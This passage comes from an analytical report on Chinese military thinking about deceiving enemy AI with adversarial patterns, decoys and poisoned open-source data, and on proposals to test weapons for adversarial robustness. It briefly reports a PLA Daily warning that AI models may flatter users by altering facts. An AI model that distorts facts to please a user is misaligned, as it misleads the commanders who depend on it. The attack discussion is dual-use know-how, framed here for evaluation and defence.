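| Target | Rank targets, choose when to strike and estimate collateral damage | A useless strike order |
| Engage and assess | Help to judge the results | A failed attack, or a wrong decision about whether to strike again |

A defender can feed altered data to an enemy's AI without breaking into its computer network, because the enemy's own sensors collect the pattern from the target and pass it on. Chen proposes placing the pattern on the target as a texture, a coating or an arrangement of spotlights. Unless the defender has also broken into the network, altered data can enter the find step only when a sensor collects information about the target. The idea is practical in one respect, because the defender controls the surfaces of its own buildings and vehicles.

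The argument is strongest for the fix step, where a model analyzes an image of the object. It is weaker for the target step, where Chen claims that an attacker can disrupt any AI module at will. A program that ranks targets may receive only a label and a location, such as "fuel depot" and a pair of coordinates, rather than the original image. A pattern can corrupt the label, but it won't automatically exploit a fault in the ranking program or the one that estimates collateral damage. Each of those programs would need its own attack, which would have to pass through the image recognition system intact.

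The formula also measures only time, and a misled model doesn't necessarily take longer than a correct one. If it identifies a school bus as a missile launcher with high confidence, the kill chain may close on schedule and destroy the wrong vehicle. Chen's measure would show no delay, even though the result could be worse than a failed mission.

### The simulated attack on an airfield

Chen tested the idea in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame. The blue side attacks an airfield with reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone, an E-3 early-warning aircraft and F-35 fighters. The red side defends it with ground-based air defenses and F-22 fighters, so both sides fly American aircraft.

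In the normal scenario, the drone finds the airfield almost at once, and the F-35s destroy the target. In the other, the drone scans the buildings but can't identify the target. The blue commander knows from other intelligence that a target is in the area, so he sends the drone back for a closer look. It identifies the target from about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometers), where red's air defenses quickly shoot it down. The drone's approach also reveals blue's intentions, and the commander abandons the attack.

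| Result | Normal target | Target with simulated adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition coefficient | 1 | Random, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Total mission time | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

The large differences come from a number that Chen entered by hand. To represent adversarial examples, the simulation lowered the recognition coefficient from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. Chen didn't create a pattern, show it to a detector or attack any other model. The game therefore shows what might happen if the drone recognized the target less well, but Chen assumed that an adversarial example would have that effect.

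The same change could represent smoke, a camouflage net or bad weather. Chen's tests include no equivalent of the random paint in the RAUCA tests, so the results can't show that adversarial examples work better than ordinary concealment.

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is also too wide for one result to be informative. If the coefficient were the drone's chance of recognizing the target on each look, the drone would need an average of 1.1 looks at 0.9 and ten at 0.1. Chen gives one set of figures for each scenario and doesn't state the number of runs, the values drawn or how much the results varied. If each set comes from one run, a different draw could have produced a short delay and a successful attack.

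The mission failed, so the 31 minutes are the time until the commander gave up, not the time needed to destroy the target. They do not show that adversarial examples made the same attack take five times as long. Chen also describes the simulation as an attack on only the find and fix steps, so the simulation provides no evidence for the predicted effects on the target and assess steps.

An airfield doesn't move, so an attacker can usually get its coordinates from maps or earlier satellite images. A pattern might still hide which building holds the aircraft, but a mobile missile launcher would have been a better test of the idea, because an attacker has to find it again each time it moves.

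Despite these weaknesses, the simulation shows a believable sequence in which a sensor that can't identify something from a distance has to move closer, which exposes it to attack and warns the defender. Any successful concealment could have this effect. To estimate how much adversarial examples contribute, a researcher could measure how an optimized pattern and ordinary camouflage affect a real detector at several distances, enter both sets of results into the game, and run each case hundreds of times.

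### Would the attack work in war?

The main objection to the military use of adversarial examples is that an army rarely knows its enemy's model. Chen's paper doesn't explain how the red side learned enough about the drone's software to design a pattern against it. An attack built on a substitute model may not work on the enemy's, and the pattern in Chen's paper would have to work from more than 5 kilometers away, much farther than in the painted-vehicle tests.

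An army can reduce this difficulty by recovering the software from a crashed drone, or by optimizing one pattern against several models, as the Tsinghua group did with its thermal clothing. Neither method removes the uncertainty, because the enemy can retrain its model without giving notice. The army might not learn that its pattern has stopped working until it starts losing vehicles.

Combining sensors makes the attack harder still. The coatings and emitters that Singer and Graham describe are one possible response, since they would change a vehicle's appearance to several sensors at once, but all the false signals would have to match the same wrong object. A vehicle that looks like a truck to a camera and a tank to a radar could attract more attention than an undisguised one.

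People can also overrule a model. Defense One reports that in 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei urged tight limits on AI in war and insisted that humans keep authority over life and death. But PLA Daily articles give reasons to doubt that a human check will always work. In April 2025 the newspaper warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, and it recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practice recognizing and rejecting bad advice. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes another PLA Daily article, which warned that AI models may alter facts to suit a user's biases. A commander who already expects an attack from the north might then get false confirmation from the system that is supposed to correct him.

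According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to government signals intelligence and open-source data. The case shows that having analysts review a model's output before a military decision doesn't guarantee that they will catch an error early, though it is not evidence of an adversarial attack.

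Checking also takes time. If an army creates 200 false contacts and an analyst needs one minute for each, checking them all will take three hours and 20 minutes. Several analysts would be faster, but they would still have less time for real targets. In Chen's scenario, the human check even contributed to blue's losses. The commander correctly distrusted the system's failure to identify the target, but he sent the drone closer, which exposed it to red's air defenses.

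The best reply to these objections is that an attack doesn't have to work every time. A short delay may let a missile launcher move, and a commander may stop trusting a good system after a few known failures. Chen predicts that adversarial examples will slow military adoption of AI, and that armies will wait until models are stable and robust enough and still combine them with human work. Slower adoption would be a military effect even if most adversarial patterns failed.

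Adversarial examples also compete with simpler methods, such as decoys. An inflatable gun can fool both models and people, and its designer doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's software. An optimized pattern has an advantage for hiding a vehicle that must move and can't bring decoys along. Decoys are probably the safer choice for protecting a stationary artillery battery watched by several kinds of sensor and by human analysts.

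### Decoys in PLA exercises

The exercises that Singer and Graham describe fit that expectation. At the Zhurihe training base in northern China, Blue Force struck Red Force's artillery at night and appeared to destroy one battery after another. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

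The Red commander said he had scattered decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins" across the range. The stand-ins reproduced the signatures of units and troops. They drew Blue's fire, which revealed the positions of Blue's guns. Singer and Graham write that the decoys fooled both Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting.

The account is evidence that decoys can defeat a force that uses AI, at least under exercise rules, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the AI. It doesn't identify the targeting system, compare the system's decisions with those of human analysts or describe a trial without AI. If the people who approved the strike were also fooled by the decoys, a force without AI might have made the same mistake. The account mentions no pattern or signal designed to exploit a particular model's errors, so it provides no evidence about adversarial examples.

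Chinese forces also train to recognize decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, which pilots had to tell apart. Singer and Graham also mention a 2024 study of how an unmanned underwater vehicle could detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Only the study concerns a machine's resistance to deception, since the drill tests people. Neither needs an adversarial example, because a fake target or a false sound can mislead by resembling the real thing.

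Singer and Graham link several products to counter-AI warfare. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists radar decoy rounds and equipment that generates false target signals. Balu Electronics sells communications-jamming simulators, and Yangzhou Spark offers smoke generators, radar reflectors and camouflage nets. Armies used smoke, nets and radar decoys long before modern AI. These products may work against AI-assisted sensors, but their descriptions don't indicate that the makers optimized them against an AI model.

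An exercise could provide evidence about adversarial examples if it included both vehicles with an optimized pattern and vehicles with ordinary camouflage, and recorded the detector's outputs separately from human decisions. An army would have good reason to keep such results secret, so the lack of public evidence reveals little about what the PLA has tried in private.

### Readings from outside China

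Singer and Graham draw the strongest conclusion from this evidence. They write that the PLA treats enemy AI as a set of targets, assigns work against each part and is already putting its counter-AI ideas into action. The exercises support this for decoys and for training against deception, but not equally for every item in the scheme. The article describes no case of Chinese troops poisoning an opponent's training data or using an adversarial example.

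Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, told the South China Morning Post in May 2025 that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". His comments appear in Defense Priorities' *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025). He found the PLA's combination of hard and soft methods particularly interesting. He described the war in Ukraine and the proposed American "hellscape" plan, which would use large numbers of drones to defend Taiwan, as "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

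Morris and colleagues put more emphasis on the PLA's problems. The same PLA Daily articles criticize incompatible hardware and software, isolated data systems and commanders who don't understand data well enough. An army with these problems could still use painted vehicles and inflatable guns. A coordinated attack on an enemy's data, algorithms and computers would be much harder, since the units would have to share information quickly and agree on what the enemy's system was doing. Euronews (2026) quotes the view that China's progress in military AI is hard to evaluate.

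Western analysts have similar ideas about AI's vulnerability. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, also divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power. It concludes that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that their consequences grow as armies come to depend on AI. That conclusion fits jamming, network intrusion and strikes on data centers well, but it fits physical adversarial examples less well because the attacker changes an object and never has to enter the network.

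RAND researchers expect AI to make armies better at finding targets, but they don't expect hiding to become futile. Their findings, republished in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, suggest that armies could use AI to coordinate more sophisticated deception. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a separate study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI might affect escalation, trust and the ability to identify the attacker. For example, if a warning system gives a false alarm, its operators may not know whether it is an ordinary fault or the start of an enemy operation.

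China would face the same danger. *China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET at Georgetown University, reports that the PLA is interested in AI that processes vast amounts of open-source data for strategic decisions. An opponent could plant false information in those public sources without entering a Chinese military network. The more the PLA relies on such systems, the more it has to gain from testing its own AI against the methods that Chinese military writers propose using on others.

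## Proposals to make adversarial robustness a condition for accepting weapons

A military that expects adversarial attacks on its AI could refuse to accept weapons that fail a test against such attacks. Chinese defense researchers have published methods for scoring target-recognition systems, and some want formal standards for testing AI weapons. The proposals closest to an acceptance requirement don't specify how well a weapon must resist adversarial attacks to pass, and no binding Chinese requirement of this kind has become public.

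### Where a robustness test could enter

On February 10, 2022, Xi Jinping signed an order issuing regulations on the test and appraisal of military equipment. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, reported that the regulations outline the tasks, contents and management of such testing. Chinese test and evaluation has three main kinds of test, and each could include attacks on an AI model:

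| Stage | What the military wants to know | Possible robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance testing (性能试验) | Does the equipment meet its technical specification? | Digital attacks and printed patterns under controlled conditions |
| Operational testing (作战试验) | Can troops use it effectively in conditions close to combat? | An opposing team that paints vehicles and changes its methods during the trial |
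| In-service assessment (在役考核) | Does it still work well in the units that own it? | New attacks after each software update |

After performance testing, officials decide whether the design meets its specification, and after operational testing, they decide whether the armed forces should adopt it. A robustness requirement would put the most pressure on suppliers before these decisions, when they can still lose the order.

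Operational testing is the most natural place for an adversarial robustness requirement. Wang Zhi of PLA Unit 91776, in a 2019 study of how foreign armies test electronic-warfare equipment (*国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*), defines it as testing against opposition in a near-combat environment. He argues that testers can judge this equipment properly only in a realistic battlefield environment, because its purpose is to defeat an opponent. The article doesn't discuss AI, but the same reasoning applies to a claim that a recognition model resists deception. Wang also warns that such tests are hard to organize, since they increasingly set whole systems, rather than single devices, against each other.

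Drone swarms are even harder to test. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) argue that traditional test and evaluation falls far short for swarms, because the drones cooperate autonomously and the group develops abilities that no single drone has. The lead author works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University. The effects of an attack that does little to one drone might spread through the group, as the traitor's did in Beihang's StarCraft tests, so a swarm could fail even if each drone had passed individually.

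### Scores for target recognition

The proposal closest to an acceptance test for air combat is in *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Yang Jiashu and six colleagues argue that existing target classification systems lack a complete method for evaluating their reliability, and they want one that suits "intelligent air combat scenarios". Harbin Institute of Technology lists the paper on its research portal, which suggests that at least one of them works there. They presented it in December 2023 at a conference on information hiding and multimedia signal processing, rather than in a journal on weapon testing.

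The method evaluates a system's data, algorithm and platform (the equipment that runs the algorithm) together. A weakness in any of them can make the system fail. The training data might include few images of an aircraft from below. The algorithm might give the wrong answer after a slight change to the input. The platform might be too slow, or might need a compressed version of the model that behaves differently from the original.

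Yang and colleagues build one evaluation model for generalization, a system's ability to handle inputs that differ from its training data, and another for robustness. They also propose judging credibility by both black-box and white-box methods, which probably means without and with examining the inside of the system. These terms don't establish that anyone attacked the system.

The paper's abstract gives no formula or weights for turning these evaluations into a score, sets no pass mark, and names no attack. Yang and colleagues say the method can provide suggestions on whether a classification algorithm is usable, which comes close to advice on acceptance. But the abstract reports no experimental result or test on a real aircraft, so it offers no evidence that the method can tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. The same seven researchers make a similar complaint about decision-making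 systems, including airborne ones, in *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning* (2025).

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MFA-Net*, do report a score, for a program that helps an anti-ship missile recognize its target. The program combines radar, infrared and electronic support measures, which detect the signals a ship gives off. The researchers trained it against a momentum-based attack, using the same min-max contest as Mądry and colleagues. They then calculated a single index from three indicators:

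- Macro-F1, which measures classification and gives every class of target equal weight, however rare it is
- robustness to interference
- the speed of the answer

MFA-Net scored 0.8531, well above several other models. The team also found that performance remained stable when the strength of the interference varied. The abstract describes the index as nonlinear but gives no weights or pass mark, and it doesn't mention an outside attacker or a trial on a missile.

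A high combined score doesn't guarantee high robustness. If the index were a plain average, a model with perfect scores for classification and speed would reach 0.853 with a robustness score of only 0.56. If it were a geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), the model would need 0.62. The real formula may differ, but if it lets speed offset weak robustness, a buyer concerned about attacks would need a separate minimum for robustness.

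The radar study by Shen and colleagues reports robustness separately, as an attack success rate. But the team attacked its own model, and although that is a sensible way to improve a design, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy it.

*Review of automatic target recognition evaluation method development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) divides evaluation into three tasks: defining the measures of performance, constructing the test conditions, and drawing a conclusion or making a decision from the results. The three researchers, who work at NUDT's target-recognition laboratory in Changsha, name several difficulties, including targets that don't cooperate, varied working conditions and the subjective preferences of decision-makers.

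Any pass mark is affected by which errors commanders are more willing to accept. A commander defending a ship may accept false alarms in order to catch every incoming missile, while one operating near civilian air routes may care more about avoiding mistaking an airliner for a bomber. Two officers could therefore look at the same results and reasonably disagree about whether the system should pass.

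### Chinese experts on their own testing

Many Chinese defense experts doubt that the PLA is ready to test AI weapons well. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and people in the arms industry wrote 16. NUDT was the most common affiliation, and the Shanghai institute where Shen and Chen work also ranked near the top.

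Some of the experts warn that neural networks trained on too little data generalize poorly and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their concerns about test and evaluation are broader:

- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.
- Tests cost a lot and can be dangerous in themselves.
- The PLA lacks standards to guide them.
- It is hard to measure how intelligent a system is, which makes the system hard to trust.

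Some authors call for standards for testing intelligent weapons, drone swarms and human-machine teams. Others call for standard datasets to test AI-enabled missiles or dedicated sites to test unmanned equipment. Another proposal would have everyone involved, from component makers to end users, test their own part before anyone connects it to the rest. A standard dataset for missiles would be a step toward an acceptance test, but a fixed dataset can't include attacks designed later for a particular model.

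These articles are better evidence of what worries Chinese experts than of what the PLA can do. Bresnick cautions that many of the authors have no access to secret programs and that those who do would be unlikely to write about them. Censorship may also have removed some criticism. Because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, he treats an author's recommendation as a sign of a weakness. This is reasonable with cautious writers, but it may mistake some routine calls for more research for admissions of failure. The articles also predate the 2023 and 2025 standards on algorithms and reliability.

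American experts have similar doubts. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that both Silicon Valley and the Pentagon struggle to know whether AI works in the real world. The usual method is benchmarking, and a military pass mark would have the same weakness because it would be a benchmark with a minimum score.

### The argument for a minimum score

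No Chinese author named here sets out the full case for a required score, but it would have four steps:

1. Opponents will attack the AI in Chinese weapons.
2. A test can represent those attacks.
3. The score in that test predicts how the weapon will perform in service.
4. The military should therefore require a minimum score.

Opponents will almost certainly try to deceive Chinese weapons, since armies have always tried to deceive each other. Chen argues that every military system that uses AI algorithms is at risk of attack. PLA researchers such as Duan and colleagues have built adversarial patterns, so Chinese planners have reason to expect others to do the same. Experts in Bresnick's study already worry that false targets and camouflage can fool China's sensors.

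It is less certain that opponents will use adversarial examples. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), an article from the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledges that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's internals. An opponent without those advantages may prefer a decoy or a jammer, so an acceptance test should include these too, with a separate result for each.

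How well a test represents a real attack depends partly on how well the testers know the opponent. They may have no example of the foreign ship or aircraft that the weapon has to recognize, let alone of the pattern its owner would paint on it. China hasn't fought a war for more than four decades, and experts in Bresnick's study complain that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some of the experts point out that even battle data is hard to label, because the enemy uses deception. If nobody discovers that a destroyed "launcher" was a decoy, the testers will record it as a real one.

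Simulation can provide many more cases. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) of PLA Unit 63966 propose building digital models of the equipment, the terrain and the surroundings, then checking them through a repeated cycle of modelling, testing and verification. They built a platform for one unnamed piece of equipment and report that digital tests took less time and money than tests with real equipment. Their study doesn't cover adversarial inputs. To cover them, a simulator would also have to reproduce the details an attack exploits, such as how paint reflects light or how a radar echo changes as a vehicle turns. The camouflage tests suggest this is difficult, because some detectors did much better or worse on a toy car than in simulation.

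A test can represent some attacks reasonably well. Testers can print an adversarial pattern, put it on a real truck and fly a drone over it. This shows whether the drone's detector fails against a pattern that a competent attacker could produce now. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because an enemy might invent patterns that the test didn't cover.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

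Suppose a detector faces 300 test cases, chosen at random from a large collection, and makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit (3/300 = 1%). A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would be very expensive with live missiles.

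The 1% applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose the collection consists of ordinary paint schemes and the detector fails on one in 200. Its failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. An opponent who finds one of those failing schemes can paint it on every truck. Even though the 1% was calculated correctly, the detector's failure rate on those trucks might be close to 100%.

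An opponent with a copy of the detector who tried 1,000 schemes at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad scheme. An optimized attack would probably need fewer attempts. Without a copy, the opponent would have to develop schemes against another model and rely on them transferring to the detector.

Adding attacks to the test helps, but the results are still limited to the conditions tested. If a model withstands PGD on all 300 randomly chosen images, the result supports a low failure rate against PGD with those settings but provides little evidence about an adaptive attack. The trials must also be independent, so 300 frames from one flight past one truck don't count as 300 trials.

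Other research supports this caution. Sun Hao and colleagues at NUDT point out that deep recognition models learn statistically from large datasets, so they can give only limited guarantees of reliability. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a program to secure battlefield AI, notes that much earlier work dealt with natural changes in the data rather than attacks by an enemy. Tests that use real attacks can also mislead, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* introduces AttackBench to make them more reliable.

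The weakest part of the argument for making adversarial robustness a condition of acceptance is the inference from a test score to performance in service. That inference is most reliable when an independent team has full access to the model, a strong incentive to break it and enough time to try.

This weakens the case for treating a pass as proof of safety, but not the case for a minimum score. An army can reject a detector that fails against a simple printed pattern without claiming that every detector that passes is safe. A minimum score is most useful for removing the worst designs, and commanders would still need to plan for an accepted weapon being fooled.

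### The price in clean accuracy

A strict minimum may also exclude the better weapon, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Suppose detector A is right 95% of the time on ordinary targets and 10% of the time on altered ones. Detector B, after adversarial training, is right 87% and 50% of the time. If the opponent alters a share q of its targets, their overall accuracy is

A: 95% − 85q

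B: 87% − 37q

A and B are equally accurate when the opponent alters one-sixth of the targets. If it alters one in ten, A is right 86.5% of the time and B 83.3%. If it alters half, A falls to 52.5% and B to 68.5%. A rule requiring 40% robust accuracy would reject A in both cases.

The opponent chooses q, though, and a known weakness gives it a reason to alter more targets. Choosing A because attacks are rare today could make them common. This favors B for a weapon the army expects to keep for many years, especially if the opponent could capture and study the weapon.

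Overall accuracy also treats all errors alike. B's extra mistakes on ordinary targets might include identifying civilian vehicles or friendly forces as enemies, a danger of unreliable AI that experts mention in Bresnick's study. An acceptance rule would therefore need separate limits for clean accuracy and the most harmful errors. If no model met all the limits, the army could restrict how it used the weapon, for example by requiring confirmation from a second sensor before firing.

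### Retraining and secret attacks

Traditional acceptance works best for a design that stays the same. An AI model may change whenever its developer adds new data, and a new version can have the same score as the old one but fail on different inputs. Suppose two versions are each right on 950 of 1,000 altered images but share no mistakes. The new version then gets 50 images wrong that the old one got right. Troops who had learned when to distrust the old version could be misled by the new one.

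Repeating every test for every version would be slow, since twelve updates a year with 300 field trials each would require 3,600 trials. Testers could save time by running a large set of digital attacks after every update and repeating field trials only when the digital results changed or the update affected target recognition. The digital models that Zhong and colleagues proposed could help if testers regularly compared them with real equipment. The army should also retest an unchanged model when someone discovers a stronger attack, which it could do during in-service assessment.

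Another difficulty is deciding how much to tell suppliers about the test attacks. If suppliers know the exact patterns, they can train their models to recognize those patterns and little else. But if everything is secret, they can't prepare sensibly or check whether a failure came from their model or from a mistake in the test.

A compromise would be to publish the kinds of attack and their limits but keep the specific patterns and images secret. Testers could also compare results on public and secret patterns. If a model withstands 90% of attacks with public patterns but only 60% of equally difficult attacks with secret ones, it has probably overfitted to the public patterns. Testers would need to replace the secret set regularly, because a supplier that can resubmit its model can learn something from each result.

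Secrecy also protects the weapon, because an enemy could exploit a pattern that defeats an accepted missile. But the people who design adaptive attacks need to know how the defense works, so the supplier must show them the model. An army could put a small independent team inside the testing authority and give it access to both the model and the patterns that defeat it. The team would hold a list of the weapon's known weaknesses, which an enemy would have good reason to try to steal.

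### Published rules and procurement notices

China has general rules for accepting military equipment. The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023) is a military standard that replaced two from 2006 and took effect on October 1, 2023. It covers the basis, principles, scope, methods and procedures of inspection. Neither this standard nor the 2022 regulations is publicly known to require a minimum score against adversarial examples. Voluntary standards also continue to appear, including *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025) from CICC, the command-and-control society that issued the reliability standard.

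Procurement notices might include a requirement that the general rules leave out. For its 2026 study, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those it examined had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. One request sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for communications with "high reliability", but a reliable link can still transmit a wrong answer.

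The collection contains no requests for major weapons systems, where a formal acceptance requirement would matter most. It excludes classified documents, and the study largely leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later research. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily search them for robustness clauses. A three-month prototype project would leave little time for an independent team to attack the model, retrain it and attack it again.

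The PLA may have a secret robustness requirement, or individual contracts may contain one. It would have good reason not to publish either, since an opponent could use the pass mark and the list of attacks to work out what the weapon had not been tested against.
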